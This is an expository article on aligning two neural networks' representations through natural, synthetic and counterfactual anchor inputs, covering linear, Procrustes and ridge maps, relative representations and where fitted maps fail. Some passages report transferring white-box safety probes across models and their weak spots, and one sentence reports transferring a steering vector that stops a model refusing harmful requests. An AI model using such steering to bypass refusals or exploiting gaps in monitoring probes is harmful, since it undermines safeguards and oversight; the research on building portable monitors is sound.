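# Synthetic and counterfactual anchor inputs for aligning two models' representations

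## Maps between two models and the anchors used to fit them

Two neural networks trained separately can represent the same information about an input with quite different numbers. Representation alignment is the attempt to convert one network's internal numbers into the other's. The usual procedure is to give both networks the same inputs, record their activations at some layer, and fit a function from the first network's activations to the second's. The inputs used for fitting are called anchors. Most anchors come from ordinary data, which contain few rare situations, so the fitted function can be wrong about the cases that matter most. Synthetic and counterfactual anchors are inputs that people make or edit to cover those cases.

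### Representations and their coordinates

A network processes an input layer by layer. Each layer produces a vector of activations, one number per neuron, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Two models give two such matrices, and row i in each corresponds to the same input.

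The two models' rows for the same input will look nothing alike. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of a fluffy Persian cat. One image classifier encodes it as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, while another, equally accurate, encodes it as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23.

Some of this disagreement has no effect on what the models compute. Suppose a layer outputs the vector h and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace h by Qh, and replace W by WQ⁻¹. The next layer now computes WQ⁻¹Qh, which is still Wh, so the representation's coordinates have changed without changing the network's behaviour. Murphy and Brostow (2026) make this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, then narrow it for the transformers they study (the architecture behind current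 language models). These normalise the vector before each layer uses it, and apart from a constant shift in some of them, only rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings pass through that step without changing the function. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) show the effect by training the same small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, several times on handwritten digits, with each image compressed to two numbers. Plotted on a plane, the representations from different runs look like rotated or mirrored copies of one another.

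The rest of the disagreement may be real. One model may encode information that the other lacks, and no change of coordinates can supply it. Researchers disagree about how readily to treat two representations as equivalent. Klabunde and colleagues recount that some wanted to do so whenever an invertible linear transformation connects the two, since a following linear layer could undo it. Critics replied that training is not invariant to such transformations. They also pointed out that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, the criterion makes all full-rank representations equivalent, which is absurd.

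Some models' representations differ almost entirely in their coordinates. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used vectors from one face-recognition network to search for the same person among vectors from another. With the networks ArcFace and AdaFace, the best match on one benchmark was the right person in 0.57% of searches. A single rotation, fitted on other people's photos, raised this to 98.53%. For CLIP and ALIGN, general image-and-text models not trained to recognise faces, a fitted rotation raised it from 0.20% to 94.59%.

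### What a map is for

A map is a function, usually linear or affine (linear plus a constant offset), that takes model A's representation of an input to model B's representation of it. One reason to want a map is to avoid training a separate probe for each model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to detect that the model is about to answer wrongly, and it works only in that model's coordinates. A map from A to B converts A's activations into B's coordinates, so a probe trained on B can be used on A as well.

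Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested this kind of reuse on text classifiers. A sentiment classifier trained on Google's Gemini vectors scored 94.5% on those vectors and 93.1% on OpenAI vectors passed through an affine map. The largest drop they report was from 97.0% to 91.2%, on a dataset of question types. They also passed one language model's final state through a map into another model's output layer. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% with Llama3-8B's output layer. Llama scored 58% by itself and 48% with Qwen's output layer.

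In Gorbett and Jana's layer-by-layer test, linear maps failed almost completely at early and middle layers and worked only at the last one or two. Murphy and Brostow got good transfer between language models at about half depth, but instead of ordinary activations, they mapped directions that raise the probability of a given word. The depths at which a linear map works seem to depend on what it maps and how the result is scored.

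The remaining use of these maps is to compare the two models. If a simple map fitted on some inputs also works on others, that is evidence that the models encode the same things. Because the map itself is the evidence, one that fits for the wrong reason is especially harmful here.

### The fitting problem

Write X for the matrix of model A's representations, with one anchor per row, and Y for model B's representations of the same anchors in the same order. The task is to find the matrix M that minimises

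‖XM − Y‖²,

the sum of squared differences over all anchors and all of B's coordinates. It is common to subtract the mean from every column first, which takes care of the offset in an affine map.

A small example will help. Two driving models see the same scenes. Model A has two coordinates: x1 describes the ordinary road layout, and x2 registers a person lying on the road. One coordinate of model B, y, is truly

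y = 2x1 + 3x2.

Each anchor contributes a row (x1, x2) to X and a number y to Y. The column of M that produces y has two weights, whose correct values are 2 and 3. The fit has to estimate them from the anchors alone. Real representations are noisy and have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two coordinates are enough to show how the choice of anchors can make the map wrong.

Three versions of the problem are in common use, and they differ in what they allow M to be.

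An unrestricted linear map can rotate, shear, and stretch some axes more than others. The least-squares solution is M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY when XᵀX is invertible. Otherwise, the pseudoinverse of XᵀX replaces the inverse.

The orthogonal map allows only rotations and reflections, so it preserves all lengths and angles. Finding the best such map is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which also has an exact solution. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches along axes. The solution drops Σ and sets M = UVᵀ. If the two models have different widths, one can pad the narrower one with zeros, as Rubab and colleagues do. Every column of an orthogonal matrix has length one, but the column (2, 3) in the driving example has length √13, about 3.6, so an orthogonal map cannot express that relation without a separate scale factor.

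Ridge regression allows any matrix but penalises large weights. It minimises ‖XM − Y‖² + λ‖M‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and its solution is M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. The penalty shrinks weights towards zero, most strongly in directions along which the anchors barely vary. It also guarantees a unique solution, even when the anchors have no component in some directions.

None of the three maps is best in every comparison. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares maps between language models trained on different single languages. On all 36 language pairs, Procrustes was better at retrieval (placing a mapped sentence nearest to its translation), and the affine map with ridge had lower squared error. Both results make sense, because the affine map has more freedom to reduce the error, while Procrustes is a rotation and preserves the angles on which retrieval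 depends. In Murphy and Brostow's steering tests across language models, a rotation recovered 92% of what the ridge map achieved, and most of the remainder came from rescaling individual axes. Among face models, the ranking changes from pair to pair. On the benchmark already mentioned, Procrustes narrowly beat the unrestricted map from ArcFace to AdaFace, but from KPRPE to MagFace the unrestricted map scored 82%, Procrustes 77% and ridge 73%.

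### Matching states and matching outputs

So far, the map has been fit to match model B's own representation. Another option uses stitching, which feeds model A's mapped representation into the remaining layers of model B to complete the computation. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways to obtain the map that joins the two models.

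Direct matching fits the map so that mapped representations lie close to model B's own representations of the same inputs. All three recipes above use direct matching. The fit does not use model B's later layers, though one can run them afterwards to test the map.

Task loss matching fits the map so that the stitched model gives good outputs. Training backpropagates the output error through B's later layers and updates only the map, leaving both models frozen. This procedure does not require the mapped states to resemble B's own.

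Csiszárik and colleagues compared task loss matching with direct matching on pairs of image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. On ResNet-20, task loss matching brought the stitched model to nearly the accuracy of the original. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. A small squared error evidently does not guarantee that the map keeps the details that later layers use.

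### Relative representations

One can also avoid fitting a matrix. Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022 to describe an input by its similarity to each anchor. If e(x) is a model's representation of input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the relative representation of x is the list

cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a model's whole space leaves these angles alone, so two models that differ only in such ways produce the same list. Shifting the space does change them, which is why the vectors need centring first. The authors tried it on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, with 300 random anchors and about 20,000 words. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same word was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative ones.

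A classifier must be trained on relative coordinates before it can use them, so an existing probe can't be reused. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*. They compute the relative coordinates with model A's anchors, then invert the operation with model B's, which yields a vector in B's own coordinates. They describe the anchors as the only bridge between the two spaces. This is true of every method here, so even a method that fits no matrix depends on the choice of anchors.

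Recent papers still use the idea but change its components. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, take random anchors and cosine similarity as their baseline. They replace the anchors with learned weighted averages of data points, and the cosine with an inner product that corrects for each model's mean and spread. In one test, a classifier trained on a vision transformer's representations was applied to those of a convolutional network, an older type of image model. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, rose from 57 to 79, compared with 82 for a classifier trained on the convolutional network's own vectors. Kim, Hong and Park (2026), in *ReLATE*, connect frozen image and text models using anchors that are freely learned vectors rather than inputs. They also list recent applications in pooling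 the word predictions of different language models, recombining the parts of reinforcement-learning agents, and communication between models.

### Current practice

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (October 2026) is a good example of current work on mapping ordinary activations between language models. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues present a method named MATCHA and apply it to seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the 42 ordered pairs of models has its own map.

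The anchors are prompts from LIMA, a small collection of varied requests for facts, advice, plans and creative writing. It has 1,030 training conversations, some of which the researchers hold back for validation, and 300 test prompts. Both models read the same prompt, and the researchers record the state in every layer at the last token (a word or word fragment). MATCHA first forms a counterpart for each layer of B by mixing A's layers, using weights that it computes separately for each prompt. It then converts the features with one shared matrix and a small additional network. The map is therefore not purely linear, but it is trained by direct matching with squared error.

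The main baseline is Command-V, which pairs layers at the same relative depth and fits a plain linear regression for each pair. Between models of equal depth, the true target was the nearest neighbour of MATCHA's mapped state 83% of the time, against 54% for Command-V. A variant that kept MATCHA's feature conversion and training but used the fixed layer pairing reached 73%, so mixing layers explains only part of the gain.

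Probes transferred less well. The researchers trained a probe on one model to detect false answers to trivia questions, then applied it to another model's mapped states. They scored it by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The probe scored 0.66 to 0.69 with MATCHA, depending on the models' relative sizes, and about 0.60 with Command-V. MATCHA also did best at transferring a steering vector, a direction added to the activations to change a model's behaviour, in this case to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

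All of this used the same thousand or so general prompts, which nobody chose to suit the trivia probe or the harmful requests. The 83% was measured on other prompts from the same collection, so a map can score very well and still be wrong about situations the collection doesn't contain.

### Natural, synthetic and counterfactual anchors

The LIMA prompts are natural anchors, meaning they come from real data. For the driving models, a natural anchor is a camera frame from a real car. Recorded drives provide millions of these frames, but hardly any show a person lying on the road.

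A synthetic anchor is an input that someone generated, mixed, edited or optimised rather than recorded. For example, a simulator or an image generator could produce a missing scene. Generating text is so easy that people may do it without comment. Svendsen and colleagues test their method on small language models with 3,300 sentences that they generated from templates. But the kind of input matters. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pairs of language models agree more on natural sentences than on word lists, sentences with invented words, or lists of nonwords, even though both models in a pair always receive the same input.

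A counterfactual anchor is a synthetic anchor made by changing one factor of a real input and keeping the rest. For example, one might edit a person lying on the road into a recorded frame of an empty street, leaving the lane markings, light and parked cars unchanged. If the edit works as intended, x2 changes and x1 stays the same.

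## What common inputs leave undetermined in a map

Held-out inputs from the same collection as the anchors cannot reveal errors in situations that the collection lacks. The driving example shows why.

### A direction with no anchors

In the earlier example of two driving models, y = 2x1 + 3x2. If the anchors are three recorded frames of empty roads, where x2 is zero, model A's representations might be (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and model B's values would be 2, 4 and 6. A weight of 2 on x1 fits these exactly, but the weight on x2 could be 3, 0 or −100 without changing the error, because it multiplies zero in every frame. Adding another empty road, such as (1.5, 0), doesn't help, because all of these maps correctly predict 3 for it. The same is true however many empty roads are added.

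The argument works in any number of dimensions. Let v be a direction in model A's space along which no anchor has a component, so that Xv = 0. Choose any vector w in model B's space and add the matrix vwᵀ to M. The predictions for the anchors stay the same, because

X(M + vwᵀ) = XM + (Xv)wᵀ = XM.

For a new input with representation x, written as a row, the two maps' predictions differ by (xv)wᵀ. This difference is zero for every held-out input with no component along v, but can be arbitrarily large for other inputs. If the map includes an offset, the anchors must vary along v, because the effect of a constant component along v can't be distinguished from the offset.

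When there are fewer anchors than coordinates, the map is always undetermined in some directions. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and 1,000 anchors can cover at most 1,000 directions, so the map is undetermined in at least 3,096. Natural inputs may hardly use most of those directions, but we can't tell from the anchors which ones matter.

The fitting method still has to fill in what the anchors leave undetermined. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the weight on x2 to 0. Ridge regression also gives 0, since no other value would improve the fit to the anchors. It shrinks the weight on x1 as well, to about 1.87 when λ = 1. Plain gradient descent leaves the weight on x2 at its initial value. Procrustes preserves lengths, so it cannot map an uncovered direction to zero. If the models have equal width and one direction is uncovered, only its sign is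 free, and the choice is arbitrary. If several directions are uncovered, any rotation among them fits equally well, and the result depends on the numerical software.

None of these defaults is evidence about model B. For a real scene with a person lying on the road, (1, 1), the minimum-norm map predicts 2, but the true value is 5. It also predicts 2 for the empty road, (1, 0), so a probe that reads the predicted y to detect danger could not tell the two scenes apart.

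Relative representations have the same gap. Both (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at 45 degrees to each of the three anchors, so the two scenes get identical relative representations, and no classifier that takes only these as input can tell the scenes apart.

One anchor is enough to repair the linear map if it is faithful, which in effect means that both models respond to it as they would to a real scene of its kind.

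For (1, 1), model B gives 5. The empty roads have already fixed the weight on x1 at 2, so the weight on x2 must be 3. The map is now correct for every scene, including those nobody supplied, such as (3, 2). But the new weight depends entirely on one input, so if something about that input distorts either model's representation of it, the map will be wrong too. With λ = 1, ridge regression raises the weight on x2 only to 1.52 and predicts 3.48 for (1, 1).

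### Directions with few anchors

More often, the anchors cover a rare direction weakly. Suppose the fourth anchor is a recorded frame with a person barely visible in the distance, (1, 0.1). The true y is 2.3, but noise raises model B's value to 2.4. Least squares attributes 2 of this to x1 and the remaining 0.4 to x2, which gives x2 a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. Noise of 0.1 therefore causes an error of 1 in the weight, and the prediction for (1, 1) is 6 instead of 5.

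Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and s² the sum of the anchors' squared components along a direction. If that direction is uncorrelated with the others, the standard error of its weight is σ/s. Suppose x1 and x2 are about equally large when present, but only one frame in 10,000 shows a person. Then s² is 10,000 times smaller for x2, and the standard error of its weight is 100 times larger. Recording more of the same traffic reduces both errors but leaves their ratio unchanged.

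Ridge suppresses the noise by shrinking the weight, roughly by the factor s²/(s² + λ). For the distant person, λ = 1 gives a weight of about 0.05, so people again have almost no effect on the map's output. Tuning λ on held-out frames won't solve this, because nearly all of them show empty roads. Even if one frame in 10,000 shows a person, a map that leaves out x2 is off by 3 on that frame, which adds only 0.0009 to the mean squared error.

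### Maps on unfamiliar text

The effect can be large in language models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports maps among 11 models, fitted on prompts from nine domains. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A map fitted on one domain scored 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. Fitting on eight domains still gave −0.62 on the ninth. A single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, almost as good as the single-domain maps on their own domains.

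A negative R² means the map did worse than predicting the average would have. Dropping the missing directions alone would not necessarily make R² negative, but noisy weights or a shift in the domain's average could. Nonlinearity explains little of the failure. A more flexible kernel map added only 0.05 to R², and separate linear maps for different neighbourhoods did no better than one global map.

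A map fitted on some categories of text may already cover the directions that a new category uses. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) describes a shared space for five models, fitted on eight categories of prose. The test was to find the matching text among ten, so chance accuracy was 10%. Accuracy was 90% on commands and bare lists, which were absent from the fit, but only 30% on mathematical expressions. It was 81% on ordinary prose full of numbers, so the difficulty seems to come from symbolic notation rather than numerals. In a separate comparison, adding code and multilingual text to the fit raised accuracy on new examples of them from 45% to 84%, and lowered it on the original categories from 92% to 90%.

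However, Gorbett and Jana also fitted their affine maps on generic text from Wikipedia and IMDB, and these maps kept most of the accuracy on unrelated classification tasks. Using 64 or 128 examples from the task closed most of the remaining gap. They conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. These results are compatible with the failures above, since a classifier may need only a few directions, while R² counts the error in every coordinate. Generic text may also vary along the directions that these classifiers use.

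For the same reason, anchors can help transfer a concept without mentioning it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits its maps on neutral text and excludes the texts about the concept. A concept's direction can still transfer if the neutral text varies along it and both models respond in corresponding ways. It is hard to know whether this holds for a particular rare situation without an example of that situation.

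### Fluent descriptions of the wrong thing

Some uses of a map produce output that looks fine even when the information hasn't transferred. One is verbalisation, where a second language model describes the first model's activations in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried this across model families in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They fitted an affine map from Llama-3.1-8B to Ministral-8B on LatentQA, a dataset of questions about how an assistant will behave in a conversation. They then used a method called Patchscopes to insert a mapped activation into Ministral, which completed a prompt.

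The researchers judged the descriptions adequate on LatentQA. They then tested six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 14%. For a text about PlayStation controllers, the correct answer was Sony, but Ministral wrote about a fictional company from the video game Half-Life 2.

The map may be only partly to blame. When Llama described its own activations with the same choice of layers and no map, it scored 4% to 22%. Li and colleagues also say they may not have trained the cross-model versions well enough. The drop from same-model to cross-model scores was much clearer with LIT, which fine-tunes the describing model on activations instead of fitting a map. Llama scored 41% to 84% on its own activations, while Ministral, trained on Llama's, scored 0% to 20%. Ministral's wrong answers were generally coherent, such as naming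 Japan as the country of origin of paella, so a reader could not have spotted the failure from the text alone.

### Moving probes through shared anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026) study anchor coverage in more detail in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They wanted to move a probe to a new model without any labelled data from that model. They use relative representations made of angles, with 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety. Before measuring the angles, they join the activations from all layers into one vector so that they don't have to match layers between models. They train a probe on the angles in one model and apply it unchanged to the angles in another.

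The safety tests used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The probe had to predict whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label a model's answer unsafe. Scores are AUROC (also called AUC) out of 100. On BeaverTails, a set of curated prompts, probes scored 94.9 on the model they came from and 86.4 on a different one. On Toxic-chat, which consists of real users' conversations, the scores were 87.5 and 83.6. The transferred scores include a calibration step, in which the researchers choose the source model whose probe does best on the other source models, without using labels from the target.

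The anchors were essential for transferring probes. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so a probe from one can also be applied directly to the other's raw coordinates. On the trivia tasks, probes transferred this way averaged 48.0, no better than guessing, compared with 94.0 through the anchors.

Transfer was harder when the dataset changed as well as the model. All anchors and labels came from the source dataset. Calibrated transfer scored 79.6 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, but only 65.1 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat. Test inputs were also farther from their nearest anchor in the weaker direction, averaging 1.209 radians, compared with 1.182 in the other. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the weak transfer is related to poor anchor coverage.

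The evidence for this is weak. The distances differ by about 1.5 degrees, on angles of nearly 70 degrees, and the association across all the transfers was only moderate. An ordinary probe, with no anchors and no change of model, had the same weakness, scoring 72.7 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 83.9 in reverse. The labelled examples may therefore have lacked the relevant cases too.

Bakker and Louizos next tried anchors drawn half from each dataset, without using labels from the target. Here, they represented each anchor by an average over the model's own answer to the anchor prompt. The table gives the AUROC when both the model and the dataset changed.

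| Anchors and transfer method | BeaverTails to Toxic-chat | Toxic-chat to BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset only, direct | 61.0 | 70.6 |
| Both datasets, direct | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| Source dataset only, calibrated | 70.7 | 79.2 |
| Both datasets, calibrated | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Mixing narrowed the direct gap from 9.6 points to 1.9, but more than half of that change came from the strong direction getting worse. The calibrated average fell from 75.0 to 70.4, and the weak direction hardly changed. The one clear gain was that the calibrated probe caught 35.5% of unsafe answers in the weak direction, up from 24.9%, when the threshold was set so that 10% of safe answers were falsely flagged.

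In the driving example, adding (1, 1) determined the missing weight because the new anchor came with model B's value. In a relative representation, a new anchor instead adds a coordinate, and the probe still has to learn how to use it from the source dataset's labels, which better coverage of the inputs doesn't supply.

Adding more anchors of the same kind did little to raise scores. On the trivia tasks, scores barely changed between 100 and 400 anchors, apart from a slight decline on one dataset. In a larger test on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, scores averaged 76.8 with 300 anchors and 74.7 with 1,000.

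Transfer can fail for reasons other than coverage. A transferred mathematics probe scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 78.5. The information was present in the new model, but the old probe's weights did not suit it.

### Anchors that do not match exactly

So far, an anchor has meant the same input given to both models. Bakker and Louizos tested how closely the inputs must match. When they averaged over each model's own answer, the anchor texts differed because the models answered differently. Within one dataset, this changed calibrated transfer by at most 2.7 points. When the dataset changed too, the calibrated average rose from 72.4 to 75.0, while the direct average fell from 70.1 to 65.8.

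They also hid which anchor in one model corresponded to which in the other. A matching algorithm inferred the pairing from the distances among the anchors in each model and identified 20.7% of the 600 pairs correctly, against 0.16% by chance. Probes that used this partly wrong matching averaged 79.0, compared with 83.2 for the true pairs and 54.8 for random ones. The results varied a lot. Between model families on Toxic-chat, the algorithm found only 5.3% of the pairs, and the score dropped from 84.6 to 68.8.

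Such tolerance is plausible with hundreds of anchors, many of which have close neighbours, because confusing two similar anchors changes little. It does not extend to a rare direction with only one anchor. If someone pairs (1, 1) with model B's value for the empty road, which is 2, the weight on x2 goes back to 0.

### Selecting anchors from existing data

Before making new inputs, one can choose more carefully among those already recorded. Random selection is still common. For example, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) draw random anchors in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* and repeat their autoencoder tests with five different sets. But Svendsen and colleagues point out that random anchors don't guarantee coverage, and that information can be lost when anchors are redundant.

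Farthest-point sampling starts from one input and repeatedly adds the input farthest from all those chosen so far. K-means divides the data into clusters, and the inputs nearest the cluster centres become the anchors. The two methods treat rare inputs differently. If one frame in a million shows a person on the road, farthest-point sampling is likely to pick it, provided it lies far from the others in the representation. K-means will probably absorb it into a large cluster of ordinary streets. Farthest-point sampling will also pick corrupted frames, because they too lie far from the rest.

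Moschella and colleagues compared these methods of choosing anchors in 2022 and found similar results overall. Their score measures how high the correct match ranked, and 1 means it always came first. Between two vision transformers, farthest-point sampling scored 0.37, random selection 0.27 and k-means 0.25. Between word vectors, all three scored 0.94 in one direction, but anchors from the 1,000 most frequent words, after skipping the first 400, scored 0.84. The researchers note that k-means favours dense regions, which can be harmful.

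Coverage also depends on which model's space is used to measure it. *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) proposes clustering one encoder's space to find anchors, and acknowledges that the clusters do not carry over to other encoders. Determining the weights of a linear map from A to B requires variation in A's space, and the reverse map requires variation in B's.

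Some methods extend a small set of anchors, but they too depend on recorded data. In *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) began with 15 known pairs of word vectors and searched for counterparts to 285 more vectors. The 15 pairs alone scored 0.11 on a ranking measure, compared with 0.99 for the expanded set and 0.94 for 300 true pairs. But the last step replaces each discovered vector with the nearest existing word, so the method cannot introduce a word that isn't in the data.

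The learned anchors of Svendsen and colleagues have the same limit, because each is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and sum to 1. Every such average of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) has x2 = 0. A nonzero x2 requires a new scene, either recorded or synthetic.

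## Kinds of synthetic anchor: generated, mixed, edited and optimised inputs

When the recorded drives contain no person on the road, a scene with one has to come from elsewhere or be made. The options are real inputs from another domain, mixtures of existing anchors, samples from a generator or simulator, noise, edits of real inputs, and inputs optimised against a model.

All six rely on what Maiorca calls semantic correspondence, which means that the two representations in a pair refer to the same content. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that translation between models works even across different kinds of data, such as an image and its caption, as long as the content is the same. Recorded data usually meet this condition if both models get the same input. Synthetic inputs may not, even then, because one model may represent a pasted figure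 as a person while the other represents it as an odd patch of texture.

### Real inputs from another domain

A photograph of a person lying on a beach contains the feature missing from the dashboard camera's footage. It is strictly a natural anchor, but it comes from outside the task and supplies the missing feature as a synthetic anchor would. It works only if each model represents a person on sand much as it represents a person on tarmac. Gorbett and Jana relied on a similar assumption when they fitted maps on Wikipedia text and used them on unrelated classification tasks, and the maps mostly worked.

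The choice of domain can matter a great deal, in ways that are hard to predict. The evidence comes from federated learning, in which several clients train models together without pooling their private data. In some methods, the clients run their models on a public dataset and learn from one another's outputs. *Overcoming Data and Model heterogeneities in Decentralized Federated Learning via Synthetic Anchors* (Huang, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tested two such methods on clients that each held a different style of digit image. FedDF averaged 67.3% accuracy when the public dataset was CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of animals and objects, and 60.6% when it was Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes. FCCL scored 55.9% with Fashion-MNIST, but its training broke down with CIFAR-100.

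### Mixtures of existing anchors

A mixture is a weighted average of existing anchors. One can average either the inputs or the representations, with quite different results.

The learned anchors of Svendsen and colleagues are averages of representations. They choose a support set of K inputs and stack encoder i's representations of them in a matrix Xᵢ. The anchors for that encoder are the rows of

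Aᵢ = PXᵢ,

where each row of P holds the weights for one anchor. Every encoder uses the same P, so each anchor is the same blend of inputs in every space, although no encoder ever processes a blended input.

Svendsen and colleagues learn P by minimising four losses together. The first pulls the anchors towards cluster centres so they cover the data. The second penalises anchors that point in similar directions, and the third controls their lengths. The fourth is a contrastive loss that makes an input's relative representation in one encoder more similar to the same input's relative representation in another encoder than to those of other inputs. Svendsen and colleagues exclude the test encoder from this training.

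Averaging also reduces noise. If the noise specific to each encoder is independent across inputs, averaging K inputs with equal weights divides its standard deviation by √K. But equal weights on the whole support set would put every anchor at the mean, so the other losses are needed to keep the anchors apart.

In a test on template-generated sentences, the full method matched a sentence in TinyLlama to the same sentence in GPT-2 93% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random anchors and cosine similarity. In a separate test on images, accuracy improved greatly only when the learned mixtures were combined with the new similarity measure. Learned anchors did about as well as random ones when both used cosine similarity, and the new measure often did worse than cosine when both used random anchors.

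For a fitted linear map, mixing representations adds no information. If XM = Y holds for the original anchors, then PXM = PY holds for any matrix P of mixing weights. When the fit is imperfect, the errors on the mixtures are mixtures of the original errors.

Mixing inputs differs from mixing their representations because the models are nonlinear. The average of two street photographs looks like a double exposure, and its representation need not lie between those of the two originals. It could have a nonzero x2 when neither original does. But a blend of two empty roads that activates x2 still doesn't show a person, and model B may not respond to it in the corresponding way.

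### Generated and simulated inputs

A generated anchor is a sample from a trained model of the data, such as an image generator. A simulated anchor comes from a program that builds the input from explicit rules, and the sentence templates are a very simple case. A driving simulator, for example, can place a person at a chosen spot and record the exact position, so the content is known. Both methods work only if the source can produce the rare scene and the two models respond to it as they would to a real one.

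A generator trained on the same drives may lack the scene too, and some generators remove rare cases on purpose. *ALIGN-FL* (Gulati, Groß and Wunder, 2025) has clients share parts of their image generators so that a server can train on generated samples. It protects privacy by training with added noise and restricting the generators' decoders, and reports that both measures turn sensitive outliers into typical data points. But these measures would remove the rare inputs that an anchor set needs.

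### Noise

A noise anchor has no intended content. Its pixels may be random numbers or the output of an untrained image generator. Noise is easy to generate and contains no private information. It can also make activations vary in many directions, so that XᵀX becomes invertible and the fit has a unique solution. That solution is correct only if noise changes the two models' activations in corresponding ways, and training on real images gives no particular reason to expect this.

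Image generators that work by denoising, however, normally take noisy images as input. *InstantFusion* (2026) uses this to connect several frozen generators. It adds the same noise to the same encoded image, then passes the result through a small encoder and decoder for each generator. Training brings the encoders' outputs closer together while requiring the decoders to recover the noisy image.

### Minimal edits and causal counterfactuals

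An edited anchor starts from a real input. A minimal edit changes only the pixels or words that express the chosen factor, as in the earlier example of adding a person to a frame of an empty street. Another example is replacing "open" with "closed" in the sentence "The shop was open, and customers queued at the till".

A counterfactual in the causal sense is what the same scene would have been like if one variable had been different. The standard procedure has three steps:

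1. Abduction infers the background conditions from the real input.
2. Action sets the chosen variable to its new value, regardless of what normally causes it.
3. Prediction recomputes whatever depends on that variable, keeping the background conditions fixed.

The closed shop now has no queue at the till, but the weather is the same.

*FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) models each variable as a function of its causes plus a background term, zₖ = fₖ(causes of zₖ) + nₖ. Suppose the speed of the other cars in km/h is 50 − 40p + n, where p is 1 if a person is lying on the road and 0 otherwise. If the recorded frame shows an empty road and cars doing 56, abduction gives n = 6, meaning these drivers are a little faster than usual. Setting p to 1 and keeping n at 6 gives a speed of 16, whereas a minimal edit would add the person and leave the speed at 56.

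Jin and colleagues divide the variables into the one that is changed, those it affects, and the rest. In the driving scene, the changed variable is whether the person is present. It affects the other cars' speeds, positions and brake lights, and the speed of the car with the camera. The lane markings and the weather should stay the same.

This division leaves out timing. If the person fell half a second ago, nobody has braked yet, so the minimal edit is also the correct causal counterfactual. Ten seconds after the fall, the traffic may have stopped, in which case the minimal edit is no longer correct. The time of the change therefore has to be specified. In a video, the counterfactual frames differ more and more from the recorded ones as time passes.

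Even the causal counterfactual may not look like a typical real scene. A recorded frame of a person lying on the road often shows what put them there, such as a bent bicycle. The action step changes the person's position without changing its causes, so it doesn't add a bicycle.

To see how the choice affects a map, suppose both models also represent braking traffic. Model A has a third coordinate, x3, and model B's coordinate is now y = 2x1 + 3x2 + x3. Empty roads fix the first weight at 2, as before. The minimal edit is (1, 1, 0) with y = 5, so the weight on x2 must be 3, but the weight on x3 remains unknown. The causal counterfactual is (1, 1, 1) with y = 6, so the two remaining weights must add up to 4, but their individual values remain unknown. The minimum-norm fit makes them 2 each. This fit predicts y correctly for a person among braking cars, but it predicts 4 instead of 3 for braking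 cars with no person, (1, 0, 1).

Using both anchors gives the correct weights. Recorded frames of ordinary braking are plentiful, and combining one with either edit also gives the correct weights, provided both models respond normally to the edit. The causal counterfactual is more likely to meet this condition, since the other edit shows traffic driving on past a person lying on the road, a scene the models have probably never processed.

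### A current method for causal edits

FlexCausal encodes an image as several blocks of numbers, one for each variable, and learns the functions that connect them. To make a counterfactual, it changes one block, recomputes the downstream blocks and decodes the result into an image. During training, it encodes that image again and applies a penalty if the changed block doesn't match its new value, a downstream block doesn't match its recomputed value, or any other block has changed.

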